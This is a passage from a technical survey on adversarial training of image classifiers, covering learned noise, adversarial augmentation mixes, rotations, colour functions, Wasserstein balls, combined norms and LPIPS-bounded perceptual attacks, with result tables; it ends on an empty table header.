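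The generator turns random numbers into noise one pixel at a time and, unlike PGD, does not take the image as input. It can therefore learn the distribution of noise values but cannot fit the noise to a particular image. The noise has length ε = 135, about the same as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping. A second version lets the noise in neighbouring pixels depend on each other within 3×3 blocks, and uses ε = 70.

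Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to it. A new generator starts from scratch about three times per epoch, which prevents the search from settling on one kind of noise.

The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet-C. AugMix, described below, trains on random mixtures of altered images. Stylised images are training images repainted in the style of other pictures.

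| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | All corruptions | Without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT, independent pixels | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT, without earlier generators | 75.7 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| ANT, 3 by 3 blocks | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| ANT, 3 by 3 blocks, with stylised images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |

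Learning the noise adds 1.7 points over training with Gaussian noise, but only 0.6 points on corruptions other than noise. Without the earlier generators, ANT does worse than plain Gaussian noise, so the gain depends on the variety of the noise as well as its severity. ANT is much more effective against noise itself. The median length of Gaussian noise needed to fool the network was 39 after standard training, 75 after training with Gaussian noise and 137 after ANT.

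### Choosing the worst mixture

AugMix is not adversarial. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, describe how it builds a training image. It runs three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations on the original, then blends the results with each other and with the original. If $c_i(x)$ is the output of chain i, the blend is

$$x^*=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

where m lies between 0 and 1 and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. AugMix draws m and the weights at random. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. The set of operations leaves out those that overlap with the test corruptions, though Rusak and colleagues note that one of the remaining ones, which reduces the number of colour levels, still looks like JPEG damage.

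AugMax keeps the random operations but chooses m and the weights to maximise the loss. Its perturbation set therefore consists of all blends of four images, which is tiny compared with an L_p ball. The search takes up to ten gradient steps (five on ImageNet) and stops early, as in FAT. Wang and colleagues also changed the network's normalisation layers to cope with the more varied images. The table gives corruption accuracies in percent.

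| Test set | Network | Standard | AugMix | AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18 | 74.75 | 89.49 | 90.36 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNeXt-29 | 71.70 | 89.08 | 92.11 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-18 | 48.46 | 62.67 | 65.75 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt-29 | 47.76 | 65.37 | 68.86 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-18 | 30.91 | 34.58 | 35.01 |

Most of the improvement over standard training comes from random mixing. The adversarial step adds between 0.4 and 3.5 points, some of which come from the new normalisation layers. On a WideResNet-40-2, AugMix scored 89.01% on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary layers and 89.74% with the new ones, while AugMax with the new layers scored 90.67%. Adversarial mixing accounts for a little over half of this 1.66-point gain. An epoch on ImageNet took about one and a half times as long with AugMax as with AugMix, and ten times as long with PGD training.

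Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the attack controls more of the process. These results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in percent:

| What the attack chooses | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with standard training | 77.99 | 48.46 |
| Nothing, with AugMix | 78.23 | 62.67 |
| Blending weights (AugMax) | 78.52 | 64.02 |
| Strength of the operations | 72.36 | 56.89 |
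| Strength and blending weights | 56.61 | 38.65 |
| Individual pixel values (PGD) | 60.94 | 47.71 |

(AugMax scores 65.75% on the same network in the previous table, probably because the weight on the consistency term was different.)

When the attack controls both the strength of the operations and the blending weights, corruption accuracy is ten points lower than with standard training. The training images are harder but much less varied, and clean accuracy falls by 21 points. A full worst-case search is therefore a poor choice here for average accuracy over many corruptions. It might do better on worst-case accuracy, which this experiment did not measure.

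### Altering the weights of an image network

DeepAugment, another non-adversarial method, passes each training image through a network that outputs an image, such as one trained for compression or for increasing resolution. Random changes to this network's weights and activations distort the output. AdversarialAugment, the method of Calian and colleagues, instead searches for the most harmful change to the weights. Let c be the image network, $\phi_i$ the weights of its layer i and $\delta_i$ the change to them. The attack solves

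$$\max_\delta\;L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu$$

The radius ν limits the change in each layer's weights to a fraction of their size. Without a limit, the attack could set all the weights to zero and produce an image with no content. Calian and colleagues used ν = 0.015 on CIFAR-10. They chose this value by comparing clean and altered images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how much of an image's local structure survives. During training, they also scale back any change that lowers SSIM too far.

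The choice of image network matters as much as the radius. EDSR, a network for increasing resolution, preserves fine detail, and training with it halved the corruption error on CIFAR-10. Two compression networks blurred the small images so much that clean accuracy fell below 80% and the corruption error barely improved. On ImageNet, with images resized to 128 by 128 pixels, a combination of four image networks worked best.

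The table compares the methods on ResNet-50 by average error in percent on CIFAR-10-C and by mCE, relative to AlexNet, on ImageNet-C. AdversarialAugment uses EDSR on CIFAR-10 and all four networks on ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.37 | 82.40 |
| AdversarialAugment | 15.47 | 75.03 |
| AugMix | 12.26 | 77.12 |
| DeepAugment | 11.94 | 73.04 |
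| AugMix and DeepAugment | 7.99 | 70.05 |
| All three | 7.83 | 62.90 |

Used alone, AdversarialAugment is worse than DeepAugment on both test sets and worse than AugMix on CIFAR-10. Adding it to the other two makes almost no difference on CIFAR-10 but lowers the ImageNet figure by seven points, while clean accuracy falls by 2.3 points. Nearly all of this gain comes from contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression, where the average error fell from 59.1% to 44.3%. Errors on snow, frost, fog and brightness did not improve. Networks built for compression and for increasing resolution probably produce distortions that resemble pixelation and JPEG damage.

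The method assumes that the perturbation set covers the corruptions the network will meet and never changes an image's true class. Calian and colleagues prove that if both assumptions hold and the search is exact, the error converges to the lowest possible value as the training set grows. They tested coverage by searching for weight changes that make an image-to-image network turn a clean image into its corrupted version. One such network, EDSR, could closely imitate most of the 15 corruptions, but not snow or brightness.

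AdversarialAugment also improves robustness to small L_p attacks more than AugMix and DeepAugment do. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ radius of 2/255, accuracy was 0.47% with standard training and 41.13% with AdversarialAugment using EDSR. L∞ adversarial training reached 78.20%, so it is the better choice where such attacks are the main concern.

These comparisons date from 2020 and 2021 and use fairly small networks trained on a single data set. They are useful for ranking the methods but are weak evidence about larger networks trained on far more images.

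### When the perturbation removes the evidence

Blur, darkness and low contrast hide the features that identify an object. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) show that training on the worst perturbations of this kind can lower robust accuracy, even when the test uses the same perturbation set. They call an attack "directed" if it targets the information that determines the class without changing the class.

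Their proof uses a linear classifier and two classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each input has d coordinates. The first equals yr/2 and determines the class, while the others are random noise with a variance of 1. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so a classifier that used this coordinate alone would never be wrong. After training on n examples, with n smaller than d − 1, the robust error is

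$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{train}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\text{test}})}{\gamma}\right),\qquad \gamma\approx\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A larger training radius always raises this error. With r = 12, 1,000 coordinates, 50 examples and a test radius of 4.5, standard training gives a robust error of about 2%, and adversarial training at 4.5 gives about 31%.

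Adversarial training acts as if each example were 4.5 closer to the boundary along the first coordinate. This leaves little separation along that coordinate, so the classifier relies more on the other 999. Fifty random points are easy to separate in that many dimensions, but the rule that separates them is useless for new examples. More training data reduces γ, so the classifier has less reason to rely on those coordinates.

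Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with an attack that covers part of the image with a black 2×2-pixel square. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training on small subsets of the data and a lower one on large subsets. They report similar results for darkening and motion blur.

This does not contradict the gains from AugMax and AdversarialAugment, which were measured as average accuracy after training on the full datasets. But matching the perturbation set to the expected corruptions does not guarantee an improvement. Someone with few labelled images should use the same corrupted images to compare the resulting network with one trained in the standard way.

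## Rotations, colour shifts, optimal transport and combined norms

If a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 20 white pixels turn black and 20 black pixels turn white. A person would hardly notice. With pixel values between 0 and 1, however, the change has an L2 norm of √40 (about 6.3) and an L∞ norm of 1, so any L∞ ball around the original image that is large enough to include the shifted one includes every possible image.

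Researchers have therefore defined other perturbation sets by hand, each based on a kind of change that people tend to ignore. Such a set is useful for adversarial training only if the trainer can find the worst-case perturbation in it.

### Rotations and translations

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle θ around its centre and then shift it. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

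$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}$$

The set allows rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Black pixels fill the empty space.

The attacker controls only three numbers, two shifts and an angle, so trying a grid of values is practical. Engstrom and colleagues used five values for each shift and 31 for the angle, which gives 775 versions of each image. They compared this grid search with 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers and with picking the worst of ten random versions. The table gives the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks in percent.

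| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 random versions | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid of 775 versions | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift fooled the network more often than 200 gradient steps on all three data sets. The loss as a function of angle and shift has many low peaks where the gradient attack gets stuck, whereas the local maxima in an L∞ ball have similar heights. On MNIST the loss also has large flat regions. Even the grid gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because its angles are two degrees apart and an angle in between may fool the network.

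On CIFAR-10 images padded with a black border, which keeps the whole picture in the frame, the grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55%, so cropped corners do not explain the errors.

Engstrom and colleagues generate ten random versions of each image and train on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as standard training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, grid |
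|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62 | 2.80 | 75.96 | 31.42 |
| One random version | 90.02 | 58.90 | 65.96 | 32.90 |
| Worst of 10 versions | 91.34 | 69.17 | 76.14 | 52.76 |

Training on random versions of each image provides most of the gain on CIFAR-10 but almost none on ImageNet, where training on the worst of ten versions adds 20 points. Worst-of-ten training hardly changes clean accuracy, unlike L∞ training at large radii.

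These perturbations are large in L2 terms. In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) measured an average L2 length of 8.1 for a 10% shift of an MNIST image, close to the maximum of 8.4 that an L∞ radius of 0.3 allows. Worst-of-ten training on MNIST still reached 97.32% accuracy against the grid and 99.48% on clean images, so a large L2 length does not by itself make adversarial training fail. Here the attacker chooses only three numbers, and a modest shift or rotation rarely changes what an image shows.

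The set leaves out scaling, shearing, changes of perspective and any change in brightness or colour. When Engstrom and colleagues combined the rotations and shifts with pixel-wise L∞ perturbations, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

### One colour function for the whole image

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker choose a single function f and apply it to every pixel:

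$$(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\to\;(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

Each $x_i$ is the colour of one pixel, so two pixels with the same colour still match after the attack. For example, the attack can make every red area lighter, but it cannot add speckle to a plain red wall. It preserves edges and shading, so Laidlaw and Feizi allow larger changes than usual. In RGB, the limit is 0.1 per channel, about three times the customary L∞ radius on CIFAR-10.

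The ReColorAdv attack stores the values of f at a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. PGD adjusts these values and clips each one to its limit. The attack's loss includes a penalty for moving neighbouring grid points in different directions.

Without the penalty, the attacker could alter many pixels almost independently, because the grid has many more points than an image has colours. In CIELUV, a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences, the grid has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 points, while a CIFAR-10 image has at most 1,024 different colours. But a penalty is not a strict limit, so the boundary of this perturbation set is less exact than that of a ball.

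ReColorAdv reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0%. Adversarial training against it raised accuracy under attack to 45.8%, with a clean accuracy of 88.7%. Converting images to greyscale first did not help, because the attack can still change brightness.

A single colour function cannot represent a shadow that covers half the image, because it changes every pixel of a given colour in the same way. It also cannot represent noise or the movement of shapes.

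### The cost of moving brightness

A Wasserstein ball limits how much brightness an attacker moves and how far. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, first scale two images x and z so that the pixel values of each add up to 1. Their distance is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

$$d_W(x,z)=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\;\;\sum_i\Pi_{ij}=z_j$$

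Here $\Pi_{ij}$ is the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between them in pixels. In the white line example, all the brightness moves one pixel, so the cost is 1. Hu and colleagues measured the same contrast on real digits, averaged over the MNIST test set.

| Change | L2 length | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 5% of the width | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 |
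| Shift by 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 7.8 | 1.5 |

The transport cost grows roughly in proportion to the shift. The L2 length is already large for the smallest shift and levels off once the shifted strokes no longer overlap the originals, because moving them further doesn't increase the number of changed pixels.

The Wasserstein distance therefore ranks these changes sensibly, but the radii used in the experiments are too small to include most of them. Wong and colleagues report their main CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 0.1, which allows 10% of the image's brightness to move by one pixel. Shifting the whole image by one pixel requires a radius of 1, and their CIFAR-10 tests stopped at 0.53.

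Finding the worst case is also difficult, because PGD has to project the image back onto the ball after each gradient step, which for a Wasserstein ball means solving an optimisation problem over every pair of pixels. Wong and colleagues restrict movement to a 5 by 5 neighbourhood and solve a smoothed version of the problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the transport plan. At a radius of 0.1, their attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.7%.

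Much of that apparent robustness came from a weak attack. Hu and colleagues attacked the same trained network at a radius of about 0.1 (counting 1,024 pixels per image). Accuracy was 82% when they reran the original attack and 20% under their own, which took larger steps and followed the gradient itself instead of only its sign. Larger steps alone reduced accuracy to 55%.

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced part of the weakness to the smoothed projection. They projected a distant point onto a ball of radius 0.5, which should put it exactly on the edge. The smoothed method put it between 0.27 and 0.44 from the centre, so the attack in effect used a smaller radius than stated.

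Their exact method searches over transport plans instead of images. If a gradient step produces a plan G whose total distance, weighted by the mass moved, exceeds the limit, the method subtracts λC from G, where C is the matrix of distances between pixels and λ is a penalty weight. It then replaces each row with the nearest one that has no negative entries and the required total. It finds λ by bisection, raising it if the resulting plan still exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at a radius of only 0.005, accuracy was 65.6% under the earlier attack and 3.4% under the exact attacks.

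Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the definition. Scaling every image so that its pixel values sum to 1 discards its overall brightness, so a dimmed image is at distance zero from the original. Dividing all pixel values by 30 made the adversarially trained MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images. Their corrected set requires the altered image to keep the original total brightness and stay within the valid pixel range.

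They then trained a CIFAR-10 network on the corrected set with the stronger attack. Its accuracy was 84.4% on clean images, 52% at a radius of about 0.1, and 43% at about 0.2 and at every larger radius tested, up to about 1.6. Robust accuracy should fall when the radius grows eightfold, so this attack probably stalls too, and the true accuracy at large radii may be much lower.

Training on this set did little to improve accuracy on images with the changes that motivated it. The next table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 images with fixed, non-adversarial alterations.

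| Alteration | Standard training | Wasserstein training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 10% | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Gaussian blur, width 3 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Gaussian blur, width 5 | 17.8 | 35.1 |

The gains on blur are large, which makes sense because blur spreads brightness over short distances. On shifts, the trained network is ten points worse than the standard network, about the same gap as on clean images. On MNIST, it is worse on eight of the nine alterations tested and one point better on the other.

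Hu and colleagues suggest that the set is too permissive as well as too small. In a real shift or rotation, neighbouring pixels move together, whereas a transport plan can send them in different directions. A small radius can also permit a change of class. Moving 5% of a digit's ink by four pixels gives a transport distance of only 0.2, and might be enough to close the gap between a 5 and a 6. Limiting how much the movement varies across the image would better match the changes people ignore, but it would make the set non-convex and harder to search.

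Formal verification is also difficult for Wasserstein balls, because many verifiers start from the range of values that each pixel can take. Moving a little mass a short distance can empty any one pixel or fill it from its neighbours, so even at small radii these ranges cover nearly all possible pixel values and the guarantee is useless.

### Training on several balls at once

An attacker need not keep to one norm, so a trainer may want robustness to the union of several balls, $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$. Tramèr and Boneh studied two ways of training for this in 2019. The maximum strategy runs one attack per ball and trains on whichever result has the highest loss:

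$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{i}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The average strategy trains on all k results:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\delta\in\Delta_i}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The first matches the stated goal, but the network learns about only one norm at a time from each image. The second covers every norm at every update, but the average can be low even when the result on one norm is poor.

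Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed multi steepest descent, which chooses a norm at each step of a single attack. It computes one candidate per norm from the same gradient: the sign of the gradient for L∞, the gradient scaled to a fixed length for L2, and a change to a few of the most sensitive values for L1. It then projects each candidate onto its norm's ball, keeps the one with the highest loss and continues from there. Because the attack can switch norms between steps, it can reach points that separate attacks for each norm would miss.

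Robust accuracy on a union of perturbation sets cannot exceed the accuracy on the hardest set, and it is usually lower because different images fail under different norms. A linear classifier shows why robustness under one norm also has to be traded against robustness under another. Suppose the classifier's weight vector has Euclidean length 1, with equal weights on m of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and zero weight on the rest.

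- An L∞ attack of 8/255 moves the score by up to 0.031√m. Using a single pixel value is safest, and limits the effect to 0.03.
- An L1 attack of radius 12 can change 12 values by their full range, which moves the score by up to 12/√m once m is at least 12. Using all 3,072 values is safest, and limits the effect to 0.22.
- Against both, the best compromise is to use about 380 values, and then either attack can move the score by 0.61.

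An image has to be much further from the decision boundary to withstand both attacks than to withstand either one. But the extra distance depends on which norm the trainer adds. An L2 attack of radius 0.5 moves the score by 0.5 whatever m is, so including L2 as a third norm requires no extra distance here.

Laidlaw and Feizi combined attacks on real networks by applying them one after another. This gives a larger and harder perturbation set than the union, because one image can contain both a colour change and pixel noise. The third attack they used, from Xiao and colleagues, moves pixels along a smooth flow field. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

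| Trained against | Clean | Colour | L∞, 8/255 | Flow | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| L∞ | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Flow | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| L∞ and flow | 82.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 4.1 |
| All three together | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Adding flow to L∞ training lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and gave fairly balanced robustness. Training on all three attacks together produced a network with almost no robustness to them, and it did worse against each single attack than a network trained on that attack alone. Half of every training batch consisted of clean images, and clean accuracy stayed high, so the network probably learned mostly from the clean half. This resembles training at too large a radius, in that the perturbation set became too hard for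 the network to learn much from it.

### Distance towards other classes

Muthukumar and colleagues define their anisotropic set by asking how far a perturbation moves an image towards images of other classes. For an image x, they take up to 50 representative training images from every other class. Each such image $\tilde x$ gives an unsafe direction

$$u=\frac{\tilde x-x}{\|\tilde x-x\|_2}$$

The projected displacement of a perturbation δ is

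$$d_{PD}(x,\delta)=\max_{u}\;\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|_2},\qquad \beta=\tfrac12$$

The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ goes in direction u, and it reaches 1 when δ covers half the distance to an image of another class. If the only such image is 40 away in L2, a perturbation of length 30 gives a value of 1.5 when it points straight at that image, 0.75 when it is at an angle of 60 degrees, and zero when it is at a right angle.

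This explains how the measure can distinguish between perturbations of equal L∞ size. Even strong random noise scores low, because very little of it points in any one direction. Muthukumar and colleagues tested 150 combinations of corruption type and severity on ImageNet and found that a threshold of 1 includes most of them but excludes the average change from one class to another. No L∞ threshold did both. Severe weather and contrast changes scored above 1, so they fall outside the set.

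The set is convex because each unsafe direction imposes one linear limit. Shrinking the whole perturbation until its score is low enough quickly brings it back into the set, so existing attacks need little modification.

The measure has two weaknesses, which follow from its formula. First, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but 999 other classes with 50 images each give at most 49,950 directions, so some perturbations are at right angles to all of them and score zero at any size the valid pixel range allows. Second, such a perturbation could change the true class, because the measure uses only the classes' stored examples. It could miss cases like the hand-altered MNIST digits.

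Muthukumar and colleagues used projected displacement only to evaluate networks, and they invite others to develop training methods for it. They ran AutoAttack on ImageNet networks at an L∞ radius of 16/255, then moved the resulting adversarial examples into the projected-displacement set. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the most robust network and from 4% to 17% for the least robust. The increase is weak evidence for their view that the new set removes unsafe perturbations, because shrinking a set in any way makes it easier to withstand, and an attack designed for the smaller set would probably find more errors. The change in the networks' relative accuracy is more informative. The network that came last of six under L∞ nearly matched those in the middle under projected displacement.

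### Attacks that were not part of training

Every hand-written perturbation set leaves something out, so it matters whether robustness carries over to attacks that the trainer did not anticipate. The evidence for L∞ training is mixed. In Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments, it protected against colour changes slightly better than training on colour changes did (50.6% compared with 45.8%). It also gave some protection against flow attacks, but training on flow gave almost no protection against L∞ attacks. One plausible reason is that L∞ and colour attacks both change pixel values in place, whereas flow attacks move features around.

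A TRADES network, trained only on L∞ perturbations, did better still, with 59.2% accuracy against colour changes and 26.6% against flow. It seems to have been a larger network, so the training method may not explain all of the improvement. Even this network's accuracy fell to 5.7% against the three attacks together.

L∞ training does not make networks robust to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 6.02% accuracy against the grid search, compared with 2.80% for a standard network. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network did worse than the standard one, with 1.20% accuracy compared with 26.02%.

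Early results showed much better transfer to Wasserstein attacks. At a radius of 0.1, the accuracy of a network certified against L∞ perturbations of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%. But Wong and colleagues measured this with their original attack, so the real loss could be much larger.

In 2019, Kang and colleagues studied more systematically how robustness transfers between perturbation types, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They found that robustness to one type does not always improve robustness to another and sometimes reduces it. The effect can also depend on the size of the perturbation, so they recommend testing each type at many sizes.

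ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that grew out of this work, turns the recommendation into a standard test. Its attacks include fog and snow whose patterns an optimiser adjusts to fool the network, unlike the random fog and snow in ImageNet-C. Developers may not train on the test attacks, so the benchmark is well suited to testing perceptual training, which aims to protect against attacks not specified in advance.

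The same precaution applies to corruption benchmarks. Mintun and colleagues, cited by Muthukumar and colleagues, found that networks can overfit to the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so they built a second set, ImageNet-C̄, with ten new types of corruption. A developer who trained on changes resembling those in ImageNet-C can use ImageNet-C̄ to check whether the improvement extends to other corruptions.

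## Distances measured inside a neural network

A trainer can allow any change that people hardly notice, using a neural network to estimate how noticeable a change is, instead of listing kinds of change by hand. The trainer still searches for the worst image within a fixed distance, but measures that distance in the network's activations instead of in pixels. A variant that takes less compute alters the activations directly. Researchers also use this variant on language models, whose input is words and has no pixels to adjust.

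### How LPIPS compares two images

The usual distance of this kind is LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use a simple version of it. They pass both images through an image classifier and record the outputs of several layers. The output of layer l is a grid of $w_l$ by $h_l$ positions with a list of numbers at each position. They scale each list to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l$, and compare the results:

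$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

The scaling removes differences in the strength of activations at each position, so the distance compares only their pattern. Dividing by the square root of the grid size keeps large layers from dominating the distance.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a weight $\alpha_l$ for each layer to human judgements about which images are closer to each other. The squared distance is then $\sum_l\alpha_l\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$. They found that the unweighted distance also agrees well with human judgements, so Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

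With AlexNet as the classifier, the distance that Laidlaw and colleagues use cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. It compares the outputs of five layers, which are never negative, and two vectors of length 1 without negative entries are at most √2 apart. If a distance of 0.5 is spread evenly over layers and positions, the two vectors at each position differ by an angle of about 13 degrees. At a distance of 1, the angle is about 26 degrees.

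LPIPS often ranks changes more sensibly than L2. Kireev and colleagues measured both distances on CIFAR-10-C, using the original weighted version of LPIPS with a different network. The strongest brightening has an L2 length of 12.95, more than five times that of fairly mild shot noise (2.35), but their LPIPS distances are nearly equal, at 0.132 and 0.143. As elastic distortion gets worse, the L2 length falls from 7.37 to 4.76, while the LPIPS distance dips slightly at first and then rises from 0.151 to 0.198. LPIPS does less well on noise, where it grows very quickly with severity and follows the classifier's error rate less closely than L2 does.

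### What people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on adversarial images from ImageNet-100. Online participants saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then a second image, and said whether the two images were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers. The false-alarm rate, the share of identical pairs that participants called different, was 4.1%.

The table gives some of the results, in percent. PPGD and LPA, described below, are attacks that search within an LPIPS bound. Each attack targeted a network trained to resist that type of attack.

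| Attack | Bound | Pairs judged different | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4/255 | 11 | 44.3 |
| L∞ | 8/255 | 39 | 55.7 |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12 | 59.0 |
| Flow | 0.05 | 17 | 34.7 |
| Colour | 0.06 | 42 | 30.8 |
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9 | 68.6 |
| PPGD | 1 | 25 | 91.8 |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27 | 98.4 |
| LPA | 1 | 45 | 100.0 |

The average LPIPS distance of an attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed it (0.94 for AlexNet). Even a network with random weights gave a better correlation than L2 distance. These correlations are between averages for seven attacks at three strengths each, so they show that LPIPS can rank types of attack, but not that it is right about any individual image.

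The study also measured whether people noticed a change, but a perturbation set should contain the changes that preserve the label. People noticed the strongest colour changes in 75% of pairs, yet a bird in a slightly different colour is usually still the same kind of bird. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Their set is meant to cover changes that people cannot see, so it leaves out changes such as a conspicuous sticker on an object.

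### Searching within an LPIPS bound

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) keeps the usual min-max objective but replaces the L_p ball with an LPIPS ball, so the attacker may choose any image $\tilde x$ whose LPIPS distance from $x$ satisfies $d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon$. The inner maximization is harder because a neural network determines the boundary of the ball, and there is no formula for the nearest point in it.

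Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) approximates both the attack step and the projection. Near the current image, a small pixel change δ changes the activations by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ. With g as the gradient of the attack's loss, the best step of LPIPS length η solves

$$\max_\delta\; g^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\delta^*\propto(J^\top J)^{-1}g$$

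Inverting this matrix would take far too long, so PPGD approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method. If the new image is outside the ball, a version of Newton's method brings it back, usually in two or three steps.

The formula implies that PPGD makes its largest changes where the distance is least sensitive. Suppose two pixel values in an image affect the loss equally, but φ responds ten times less to the second. The best step then moves the second value 100 times as far as the first. These large changes are harmless if people are insensitive to them too.

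The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the hard limit with a penalty for leaving the ball. It starts with a small penalty, makes it ten times larger whenever the result lies outside the ball, and projects the final image back. Training uses a shorter version, Fast-LPA:

1. Add a little random noise to the image.
2. Compute the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of

$$\max_{i\neq y}z_i(\tilde x)-z_y(\tilde x)-\lambda\max\big(0,\,d(x,\tilde x)-\varepsilon\big)$$

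3. Make a small trial move along the gradient to see how fast the LPIPS distance changes, then choose a step with LPIPS length η.
4. Repeat ten times, raising λ from 1 to 10 and lowering η from ε to ε/10.

Fast-LPA does not project at the end, so some training images lie outside the stated perturbation set. When the classifier also supplies the distance, ten steps of Fast-LPA need 21 forward and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with ten of each for PGD. Laidlaw and colleagues call this version of PAT self-bounded. In the externally bounded version, a separate, fixed AlexNet supplies the distance, which makes training slower.

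To preserve clean accuracy, PAT attacks only images that the network already classifies correctly. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked every image in self-bounded training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 74.5%, and the share of images still classified correctly under all four test attacks rose from 21.9% to 26.8%.

### Choosing the bound

An LPIPS bound can be interpreted only if we know which network was used to measure the distance. On ImageNet-100, distances from AlexNet are about twice as large as those from a ResNet-50. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent for several training bounds. The last column is the share of images that the classifier labeled correctly under all four attacks.

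| Distance from | Training bound | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | Flow | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
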